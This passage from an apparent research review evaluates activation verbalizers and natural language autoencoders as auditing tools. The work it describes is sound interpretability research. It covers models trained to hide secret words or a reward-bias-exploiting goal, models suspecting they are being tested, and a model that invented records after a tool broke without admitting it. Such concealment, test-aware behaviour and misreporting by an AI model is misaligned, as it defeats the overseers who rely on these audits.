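| What differs between the two activations | Could copying nearby words explain success? | Could recovering the whole text explain success? |
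|---|---|---|
| The prompt, including its wording | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier text only, with the same nearby words | No | Yes |
| A steering vector, with identical text | No | No |
| The target model's weights, with identical text | No | No |

Even the designs in the last two rows don't rule out that the verbalizer is answering from its own knowledge. To rule that out, the auditor needs a verbalizer that never learned the altered facts, and should compare its answers across several altered models to check that it names the right fact for each.

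### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on a benchmark that earlier researchers had used to evaluate them. Each text mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the question asks for a related fact, such as its currency. As a baseline, they gave the text and the question directly to the same language model, without any activations or fine-tuning. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact:

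| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did poorly even though the scoring favored it. The researchers patched the activation into each layer in turn and counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs.

Li and colleagues tested whether LatentQA could work by recovering the text, since equal scores don't show that it does. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With the activations of every token at layer 15, the average score was again 0.64, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA at the same layer. With a single activation, the better of two reconstruction models led to a score of about 0.3. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 with only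 one attempt. Recovered text is therefore enough to explain the verbalizers' scores on this benchmark, though they may not work that way.

A better test uses facts that the target model knows but a reader of the text does not. This was the purpose of the researchers' invented people, a dataset called PersonaQA. The text for the test mentions a person without stating the attributes that the target model learned during fine-tuning. Besides the original version, with its stereotyped attributes, and the shuffled one, there is a fantasy version with made-up attributes as well as made-up people. Averaged over six attributes, the scores for Llama were:

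| Version | Question only, model without the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Patchscopes got most of its score on the shuffled version from favorite sports and board games. These have few possible answers, and Patchscopes had an attempt at every layer, so it had a good chance of naming the right one by luck.

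The zeros are less conclusive than they look because, although the target model had learned the fantasy facts, its activations may not have contained them in a readable form. In a version with at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted entries of the activation, averaged 0.25. LatentQA averaged 0.24 when both the target model and the verbalizer had learned about the fantasy world, and 0.27 when only the verbalizer had, so the target model's knowledge made no visible difference to how often the verbalizer gave the right answer.

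### The same words after a different beginning

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment that keeps the probed words the same while the model's situation changes. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacked necessary information. For example, one prompt might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the other only its area. They chose 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked an Activation Oracle whether the model was missing any information. In a third condition, they gave the model the incomplete problem but inserted the exact words it had written for the complete one.

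| Problem | Words at the probed position | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete run | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases. The higher rate in the second row therefore seems to come from the words, not the model's confusion. The oracle also never identified what was missing.

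This failure is strong evidence against the oracle, because even recovering the earlier prompt through text inversion could have helped it. But for the same reason, success would not have shown that it could read the model's confusion. The study's arithmetic test, in which the oracle kept answering 10, has the same limitation, because an oracle that gave the right number might have recovered the problem and solved it itself.

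A failure can have several causes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. The oracle's probabilities can also change while its yes/no verdict stays the same. A probe trained to tell the two conditions apart could have shown whether the activations differed in a readable way.

The researchers did train a probe in their test for sycophancy, which they defined as changing an answer to match the user's stated preference. The model's reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle ranked a sycophantic response above an ordinary one about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the probe. The probe's figure is probably too high, because they tested it on its own training data.

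*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the low score to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". But the earlier study also reported a ranking score, and this tendency explains that score only if the researchers ranked the responses by the oracle's printed answers.

In another experiment from the first study, the researchers took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack, or reconsider its reasoning. They introduced a different mistake into the model's earlier reasoning but kept the words at the probe the same. In one case, they replaced a check of 17 × 23 = 391 that used an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit", but the reasoning just before the probe mentioned the units digit.

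The oracle updated its response correctly for 8 of 15 such edits, each time repeating a keyword from just before the probe. It gave the same response as before in 5 cases and a new but wrong one in 2. The researchers point out that repeating a nearby word may be the easiest way to explain a backtrack. The 8 correct updates therefore don't prove that the oracle was copying, but they provide no evidence that it was doing anything else.

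In a larger set of 2,300 points where the model changed course, about 10% of the oracle's responses were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In a separate comparison, a language model that saw only the probed words explained none of 181 cases, and one that also saw the user's prompt explained 51. The oracle did better than both, but much of its apparent success came from information in the text.

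*Building Better Activation Oracles* found a clearer advantage on a similar task with Qwen3-8B. The original oracle gave better explanations from the activations of the last fifty tokens than Qwen3-8B did from the full text, but this shows a gain over only one fairly weak reader. The paper's new training questions are meant to produce the same kind of gain. A language model splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should not be answerable from the words of the first. A stronger reader might still predict the answer from those words, so this approach also needs a text-only baseline.

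The earlier study also had some positive results. When choosing among four reasons for a backtrack, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the probed words. With 15 questions, the difference is about three answers. The oracle's advantage over a text-only model in predicting neighboring tokens was largest for previous tokens, where it scored 0.45 against 0.20.

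Its best result came from steering. The researchers added a pirate direction to the target model's activations at low strength and asked the model about its day. The reply was nearly the same as before, and a language model given the reply detected no change. The oracle, however, described the target as adventurous and contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". At higher strengths the target began to talk like a pirate, and eventually it produced only a row of fours. The oracle therefore detected the steering before it was visible in the text. This is good evidence that the oracle can read something other than text, although the experiment tested only one concept. Testing other steering directions would show whether the oracle named each one correctly or tended to mention adventure whenever an activation was unusual.

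The study's questions about censorship in China illustrate the other problem, which is that the verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge. The oracle answered these questions at least as well without activations as with them. With activations, it detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases, and an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript also detected it in 5 of 9. The researchers suggest that training the oracle had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen, which would explain why it answered readily without activations. The later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

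### Models with facts that the text lacks

Fine-tuning can give a model knowledge that never appears in the text it reads. Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles on activations from original models and then applied them to fine-tuned copies. The oracles had never learned the new facts, so they could not supply them from their own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' best-informed verbalizers could.

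The researchers made their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, in which the target's prompt was "My name is" followed by an invented name. Oracles for the open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the target models' own knowledge was fragile. The target models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but did no better than guessing on yes/no versions of the same questions.

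The oracles also did better than earlier tools on models trained to hide information. On 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that play the secret-word guessing game, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had learned to assume that the user was a man or a woman, and to deny knowing which. An oracle trained on only part of the data identified the gender 91% of the time with the best training settings, but only 65% with the second-best, where guessing would give 50%. Success on this task therefore depended heavily on the training settings.

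The results for a third secret do not rule out text inversion. The target models received hidden instructions encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the encoded instructions were part of the prompt, so anyone who recovered the encoded text from the activations could have decoded it.

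In another experiment, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between the activations of an original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt. The subtraction removes much of what the shared text contributes. One fine-tuned model had been trained to give risky financial advice, and the oracle could identify this subject from an innocuous prompt. The oracle and an existing method for comparing models both averaged 2 out of 5, which means they identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that the model had become misaligned.

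The models hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow" provide similar evidence for NLAs. Torrielli and colleagues used released NLAs without training them further on these models, and the explanations contained the hidden word at 14% to 27% of all positions. Their comparison on identical text rules out both text inversion and a fixed preference for one of the words.

These experiments show that verbalizers can read some facts that are not in the text. How well this carries over to ordinary models is less certain, because training a model for a single purpose can leave an unusually strong trace. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares that trace to a large steering vector. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce the trace by using models whose fine-tuning data included ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the data for the models with secret words and assumed genders. Even so, a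 secret that a model learns from thousands of examples may be much easier to detect than a suspicion that arises during one conversation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a more elaborate secret in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists supposed biases in the systems that score models during training, and the model had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An NLA's explanations mentioned the biases, and sometimes the Oxford study itself, even for generic prompts. Automated auditors using the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data.

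The prompts didn't mention the study, so text inversion can't explain this result. The NLA's own knowledge might, because the NLA began as a copy of the altered model and inherited its knowledge of the study. An auditor trying to uncover the secret may not care which copy supplied it. But the auditor would need to run the same NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku before treating the explanation as evidence of what the target was representing at that moment. If the NLA's explanations still mentioned the study, the target's activation would not be the source.

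### Whether a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is taking part in a test. This matters to auditors because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe the belief directly, so they varied conditions that should make it stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed to match.

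For each transcript, the NLA explained activations at 50 random tokens in Claude Opus 4.6's responses. The transcript counted as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations indicated that the model suspected a test. This makes the measure very sensitive. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of indicating suspicion, about 39% of transcripts would count.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. But a capable reader can recognize many tests from their text. On one coding benchmark, the explanations sometimes included the benchmark's name.

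Next, they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. In all eleven, the NLA flagged the realistic versions less often than the originals or equally often, although several differences were within noise. A separate Claude model compared the texts and also often judged the new versions more realistic. An NLA that recovered enough of the text could have made the same judgment, so the NLA's flags don't show that it was reading the target model's belief.

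Steering provides better evidence. The researchers made a vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA's measure rose when they added this vector at every layer and fell when they subtracted it. The six included two knowledge tests on which the model never mentioned being tested.

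The prompts stayed the same in this experiment, but the steered model wrote new responses, so the text was not identical. The researchers could have avoided this by running the steered and unsteered models on one fixed transcript. The activations that the NLA read also contained the steering vector. The experiment therefore shows that the NLA can detect this direction when someone adds it, but provides less evidence that the NLA can detect a weaker suspicion that the model develops by itself.

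A low score is weak evidence that a model was unaware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that a score of 20% means a model suspects a test 20% of the time. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, but even the explanations of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

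An auditor can also ask an Activation Oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking this with the two options in both orders and averaging the results, which corrects for an oracle that favors whichever option comes last. Averaging doesn't show whether the oracle is reading the model's belief or judging from recovered text that the conversation looks like a test.

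### Reasoning that the model never writes

If a model solves a problem without writing out the intermediate steps, those steps exist only in its activations. A verbalizer that could report them would be especially useful, but the evidence that NLAs can do this is mixed.

Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer math problems with just a number, and ran NLAs on the last token before the answer. A language-model judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a suitable technique, such as Vieta's formula, which relates the solutions of an equation to its coefficients. The NLAs improved on this test early in training, then got worse, even though they kept improving at preserving the activation. The researchers suggest that details of the calculation may not be worth including when the only goal is to reconstruct the activation.

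The test also doesn't cleanly separate the target model's reasoning from the text it has read. An NLA that recovers the topic of a problem can name a suitable technique whether or not the target model used it. Problems the model gets wrong would be more informative, because an explanation might include an intermediate value that leads to the wrong answer but not the right one. Even then, a verbalizer that recovered the problem and the model's upcoming answer could work backward to a plausible mistake. For a stronger, causal test, the auditor could change the intermediate value in the activation and check whether the answer changes to match, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

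Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's explanation shows why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether Qwen's answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the mark had influenced Qwen.

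The transcript doesn't state what Qwen would have done without the mark, so recovering the text doesn't directly give the answer. But a reader could guess well, since the mark is a likely cause if Qwen missed a question it would normally find easy, so the comparison should include a judge that reads the transcript. NLAs improved on this test only during the first 100 steps of training, and the researchers' changes to the training method didn't help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen and others, who found that several methods, including NLAs, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

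A third test examined cases where Qwen invented a record because a tool was broken and didn't admit it. Some explanations included phrases like "mock license records", which the researchers treat as a sign that Qwen knew the record was false. But if the transcript shows that the tool failed, a careful reader can also tell that the record is invented.

### Separating reading from answering

When a verbalizer answers questions directly, its answers don't show whether it recovered the text along the way. Zhao and colleagues make this step visible by using two models. The first, the inverter, writes out a reconstruction of the text without seeing the question, and the second answers the question from that reconstruction.

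The researchers first trained the inverter to reproduce source texts. They then had it write eight reconstructions of each training text and trained it to prefer the better ones. A good reconstruction contained the answers to questions about the text's gist and details, and had the same names and numbers as the original. For Llama-3.1-8B, this preference training raised the overall score from 0.458 to 0.608. In a related experiment, training only on the preferred reconstructions, without contrasting them with rejected ones, helped very little.

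The auditor can use the intermediate text to find where an error arose. Suppose the system names the wrong host for an award ceremony. The inverter made the mistake if the reconstruction also has the wrong host, and the answering model made it if the reconstruction has the right one. The auditor can also ask the answering model the questions without any text, to measure how often it guesses correctly. On the clinical summaries, it gave the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time without the text.

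The full system also scored 70% on that question. It had scored 96% before the preference training, and verbalizers that answer directly scored 99% to 100%. The activations therefore contained the patient's sex, but the inverter no longer recovered it reliably. A fact missing from a reconstruction may still be in the activation. The same training made the system better at capturing general meaning. It correctly described the intent of 77% of a set of harmful requests, up from 64%, compared with 66% for the best direct verbalizer.

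This design openly performs text inversion rather than excluding it, which makes it a useful baseline for other verbalizers. It works only from the activation, so it is a closer match to a verbalizer than a model that reads the complete transcript.

The two-stage system would be especially useful on models that hide a secret word. Its inverter learned to reproduce source texts, so it should leave out a word that the text doesn't contain. If a direct verbalizer names the right word for each model on identical text and the two-stage system does not, the verbalizer's advantage can't come from recovering the text. If the inverter does write the secret word, the auditor can compare the reconstruction with the source text and see that the word didn't come from it.

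## Reconstruction and the checking of single claims

Training a natural language autoencoder also produces a reconstructor, a second model that turns an explanation back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the explanation must have carried information about it. An auditor can run this check without the source text or a judge. However, a close reconstruction does not show that the explanation is true, so an auditor who wants to rely on a particular claim has to check that claim separately.

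### The objective and the fraction of variance explained

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned map converts the last vector it computes into a guess at the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation *h* to length 1 and train the two models to minimize

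L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over activations *h* and sampled explanations *z*, where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that lead to smaller errors. Nothing in this objective requires readable English. To keep the text readable, the researchers penalize the verbalizer when its word probabilities move away from those it had after supervised training.

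They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here *m* is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Supervised training alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, while the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

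Some researchers report cosine similarity instead, which can make a reconstructor look better than it is because all activations have so much in common. Suppose the mean of the unit-length activations has length 0.8. A useless reconstructor that ignored its input and always output the mean direction would have an average cosine similarity of 0.8. The variance in this example is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so a good reconstructor with an FVE of 0.70 would have an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, only 0.15 higher than that of the useless reconstructor.

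If explanations did not depend on the activation, no reconstructor could beat a constant guess on new activations. A clearly positive FVE on activations outside the training data therefore proves that the explanations depend on the activation. It also sets a lower limit on the information they carry. For a single normally distributed number, explaining 70% of the variance takes at least ½ · log₂(1/0.3) = 0.87 bits. An activation has thousands of numbers with very unequal variances, so no simple formula converts its FVE into bits. For example, if activations fell into two tight clusters, one for cheerful texts and one for gloomy texts, a verbalizer could reach a high FVE with one bit by choosing between two stock paragraphs.

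### Why a good return can hide a bad middle

People who can't read a translation often check it by translating it back. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) tested whether this predicts the quality of a translation system or how easily a text can be translated, and found it a poor predictor of both. In one example, a system translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "Melharuco para o tat", which names a bird and leaves the last word in English, yet the translation back into English was perfect.

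Later work was more favorable to the method. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues) found that it allows accurate automatic evaluation of modern neural systems. But *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, cites evidence that round-trip scores based on meaning agree well with human ratings of whole systems and only weakly with ratings of single sentences. The backward system can also recover the original content from a wrong translation, which makes that translation look correct. In an experiment with 52 users that the study cites, seeing a back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve them.

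This weakness is worse in an NLA. Translation systems are normally trained on human translations, which limits the meanings they can assign to a Portuguese word. An NLA's reconstructor is trained on the verbalizer's own output, so training can produce any wording that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, even if the words don't have their usual meanings.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. A successful reconstruction shows that the information is there. They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California. The model then gave Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the researchers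 had misunderstood the representation, the model's answer could have shown it. In an NLA, by contrast, the model that tests the explanation was trained together with the one that writes it.

### Information that earns no reward

The score also overlooks some true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point in one of four directions: right, left, up or down. Because the activation *h* and the guess *u* both have length 1,

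‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 · (h · u)

The best guess points along the mean of the directions consistent with the explanation, and its average error is 2 minus twice the length of that mean.

| What the explanation reveals | Directions left | Length of their average | Smallest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
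| "Right" | Right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each halve the possibilities, so each provides one bit of information. But "horizontal" gets no credit because right and left cancel. An NLA's explanation might likewise get little credit for stating that a text expresses a strong opinion but not which side the text takes. Lek and colleagues prove that this can happen even with the best possible reconstructor, but they do not measure how often real activations cancel this way.

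An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and asks it to remove the noise. In an illustration of the method, the true direction points right, at (1, 0), and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5). Without an explanation, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" has 44%, so the best estimate lies between them, at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. Adding the explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", which moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

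When there is hardly any noise, every explanation scores about the same because the activation is visible anyway, and pure noise brings back the original blind spot. Lek and colleagues therefore add up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. On this scale, "horizontal" scores about log 2 nats, or one bit, as it should.

### Confabulation alongside good reconstruction

Lek and colleagues also had a language model split explanations into separate assertions and compare each with the source text. The judge had to quote the text for every assertion it marked as supported or contradicted. It skipped predictions of later text and claims about the target model's hidden computation. These are the percentages of assertions that the source text contradicted or did not support:

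| Target model | Released NLA | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The same released NLAs preserved enough information for a judge who read only an explanation to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. One explanation from a Qwen NLA shows how both results are possible. The source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader learns that the text reveals someone's real name and could guess that the surname ends in "-zell".

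Flow-NLA kept nearly all of the gain in usefulness and made about half to two thirds as many writing errors. It also made fewer unsupported assertions, though most of its assertions were still unsupported. The blind spot explains why some true information goes unrewarded but not why false details appear, so it doesn't fully explain the improvement. Lek and colleagues caution that they ran the models differently, which limits what they can attribute to the new reward.

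In the retrained NLAs, confabulation rose by up to 11 percentage points during training. An index that averages confabulation and writing errors correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. This correlation is weaker evidence of cause than it appears, because FVE also rises during training and will correlate with anything else that rises steadily. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their Claude NLAs made false claims at a substantial but roughly constant rate throughout training.

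Anthropic's measure counts only verifiably false claims, while Lek and colleagues also count unsupported ones. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, gave each claim a truth score between 0 and 1, with generous partial credit, and also found a decline. In their standard Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the average score fell from 21% after supervised training to 7.6% at the end of training.

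Both replications used target models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are probably much smaller than the Claude models. Length may also matter, since the open-model NLAs write at most 150 tokens and the Claude NLAs can write nearly 500. A tight limit could cause a verbalizer to replace accurate sentences with dense fragments that help the reconstructor. Training NLAs for one target model at both lengths would test this. Until someone runs that test, an auditor should measure the rate for the particular NLA in use and not assume that more training has improved it.

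### Starting from false explanations

In their main experiment, Zhang and Turner varied the summaries on which an NLA is first trained. In one version, they ended every summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence, but reconstruction training removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries as metaphors, the theme faded more slowly, to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

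Training discourages sentences that appear in every explanation, because they take up space without helping the reconstructor. This favors explanations that depend on the activation, but it does not discourage false text that varies with the activation.

In the next version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard one, although the average truth score of its claims was 0.7%. Two NLAs can have almost the same FVE while one makes about ten times as many true claims. A comparison across models also suggests that FVE does not reliably indicate how often claims are true. Zhang and Turner cite an FVE of 0.61 for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, whose claims were true far more often than those of either Qwen NLA.

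The reconstructor may have been relying on a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the source text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text. This NLA reached 0.67. False statements can also carry information if they vary regularly with the text, as the invented surnames do.

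### Tests for private codes

A private code is wording that the reconstructor understands and a human reader doesn't, or understands differently. Some of Anthropic's early runs without supervised training ended in garbled text even as FVE rose, so such codes are a real possibility. To look for them in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, shuffling the snippets and translating everything into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow during training. Summarizing the explanations in two or three sentences, or rewriting them to remove contradictions, caused a large drop, but these changes also delete information.

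These results make it unlikely that much of the information is in word order, punctuation or unusual phrasing. They can't rule out a code based on meaning, such as Denamganaï's swap of "reward" and "penalty", because a faithful French translation would preserve the swap and FVE would hardly change. Explanations full of false but regular claims could also pass these tests.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this second kind in small models trained on template stories, where the correct value of every template slot was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the proportion of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not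 just the result of a worse reconstructor.

An auditor can make the same replacement in a real NLA. Denamganaï did so when comparing true and false accounts of conversations. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another NLA family did no worse than the original. For Gemma, the original did better than the replacement on explanations from its paired verbalizer when the accounts appeared word for word, which suggests some private convention between the two models.

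Another test edits an explanation and checks the effect on the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. If the explanations had used a code that swapped the meanings of "reward" and "penalty", the edit should have pushed the model toward even answers instead. Šekrst and Geld accept that the result links the activation to the model's choice, but point out that the added vector may act like a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model held a belief about rewards.

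### Deleting or changing one claim

The reconstructor can also test a single claim *c*. The auditor removes it from the explanation and computes

effect of c = ‖h − ĥ(z without c)‖² − ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

A positive effect means that the claim helped reconstruction. In explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. Removing false claims related to the topic hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy in individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

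Deleting a claim shows whether it improves the reconstruction, but not whether its specific content matters. Removing "The meeting was in Paris" might make the reconstruction worse because it also removes the information that there was a meeting. Dingeto therefore replaces one detail at a time with a false alternative, such as Paris with Madrid, and calls a claim grounded if the reconstruction gets worse by more than a set amount.

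On the released Qwen NLA, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, although the explanations reconstructed the activations well overall. The true figure is probably higher, because in a check the method recovered only 28% of topics that the activations did encode. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many of the details may not have been in the activation. Reconstruction held up under paraphrase but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist.

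Whether a claim is grounded means little until the auditor also knows whether it is true.

| | Source text supports the claim | Source text does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction depends on it** | The wording probably carries this fact | The wording carries something else, possibly through a private code |
| **Reconstruction does not depend on it** | A lucky guess, a repetition, or a detail too fine for the reconstructor | A confabulation that training does not penalize |

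This test differs from the per-token log-probability gap, which measures whether the activation led the verbalizer to write a word. A false surname can have a large gap, because no other activation would have produced it, and still make no difference to the reconstruction.

### Finding unsupported words in translation

Claim deletion closely resembles contrastive conditioning, a method for checking translations. In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) score a translation by its average log-probability per token given the source. To find omissions, they delete one phrase at a time from the source. If deleting "after landing" from an English source makes the German translation more probable, the translator probably left that phrase out. To find additions, they delete phrases from the translation instead and score the source given what remains. If deleting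 a phrase makes the source more probable, nothing in the source supports that phrase.

The method worked much better for omissions than for additions, which are the errors closest to confabulations. Human raters confirmed an omission in 36% of the passages it flagged for English–German and 14% of those it flagged for Chinese–English. For additions, the figures were 2.3% and 1.2%. Differences in sentence structure between the languages caused some of the false alarms, and real additions were rare in the data.

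For an NLA, scoring the source given the translation corresponds to measuring how well the reconstructor predicts the activation from the explanation. An auditor should therefore note when deleting a claim reduces the error, since the claim was making the reconstruction worse. The low precision in translation doesn't carry over directly, because where more than three quarters of claims are unsupported, flagging claims at random would be right more than three quarters of the time. A fair test is whether the method ranks unsupported claims above supported ones.

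The auditor could also leave out the activation and have an ordinary language model score the source text given the explanation with and without each claim. This would detect claims that don't fit the text, even for verbalizers without a reconstructor. Nobody seems to have tried this on activation explanations, and the results for additions are a reason to test it on known errors first.

### Recurrence, themes and the choice of tokens

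Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained each of the last ten tokens of a text separately and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But neighboring activations share much of their content, so ten mentions count for less than ten independent pieces of evidence. A claim that comes from the prior will also recur, as "book" did, so the auditor should also check whether it appears in explanations of unrelated texts.

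Broad claims are true more often than narrow ones. Zhang and Turner cite figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA in which 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. This fits Anthropic's advice to read NLA explanations for their themes. But part of the difference arises because broad claims are more likely to be true by chance. "The text is about history" is true of far more texts than "the text mentions King Jungjong". To find out how much of the 64% comes from reading the activation, the auditor can score the same thematic claims against other texts from the collection.

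Explaining every token to look for recurring claims is rarely practical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the limit at around ten thousand tokens per transcript. Torrielli and colleagues studied which positions to explain, using their 4.7 million explanations of transcripts with prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) or concealment. They compared thirteen signals from the target model's computation with a simple ranker that used only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the model's reply. The ranker beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. On three of the four datasets, explaining only the 5% of positions it ranked highest kept about 96% of the success rate from explaining every position.

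Success here means finding an explanation that mentions the threat, whether or not the explanation's details are true. The ranker also learned from labeled examples where the threat was always in the same part of the conversation, so it might miss a threat elsewhere. For checking claims, a sensible compromise is to use such a ranker to find a few promising places, then explain several neighboring tokens at each.

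### Training the target model to be readable

As a remedy, Dingeto proposes changing the target model with a method called RECAP, which trains the model so that small linear classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations, such as which of 64 content words appeared recently. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with and without RECAP, and then trained a new verbalizer for each version. The words the verbalizer stated were true 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. RECAP raised the model's ordinary text-prediction loss by about 0.01 nats per token, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

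The comparison also shows that groundedness can be misleading. Without RECAP, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the stated words, but only 6% were true.

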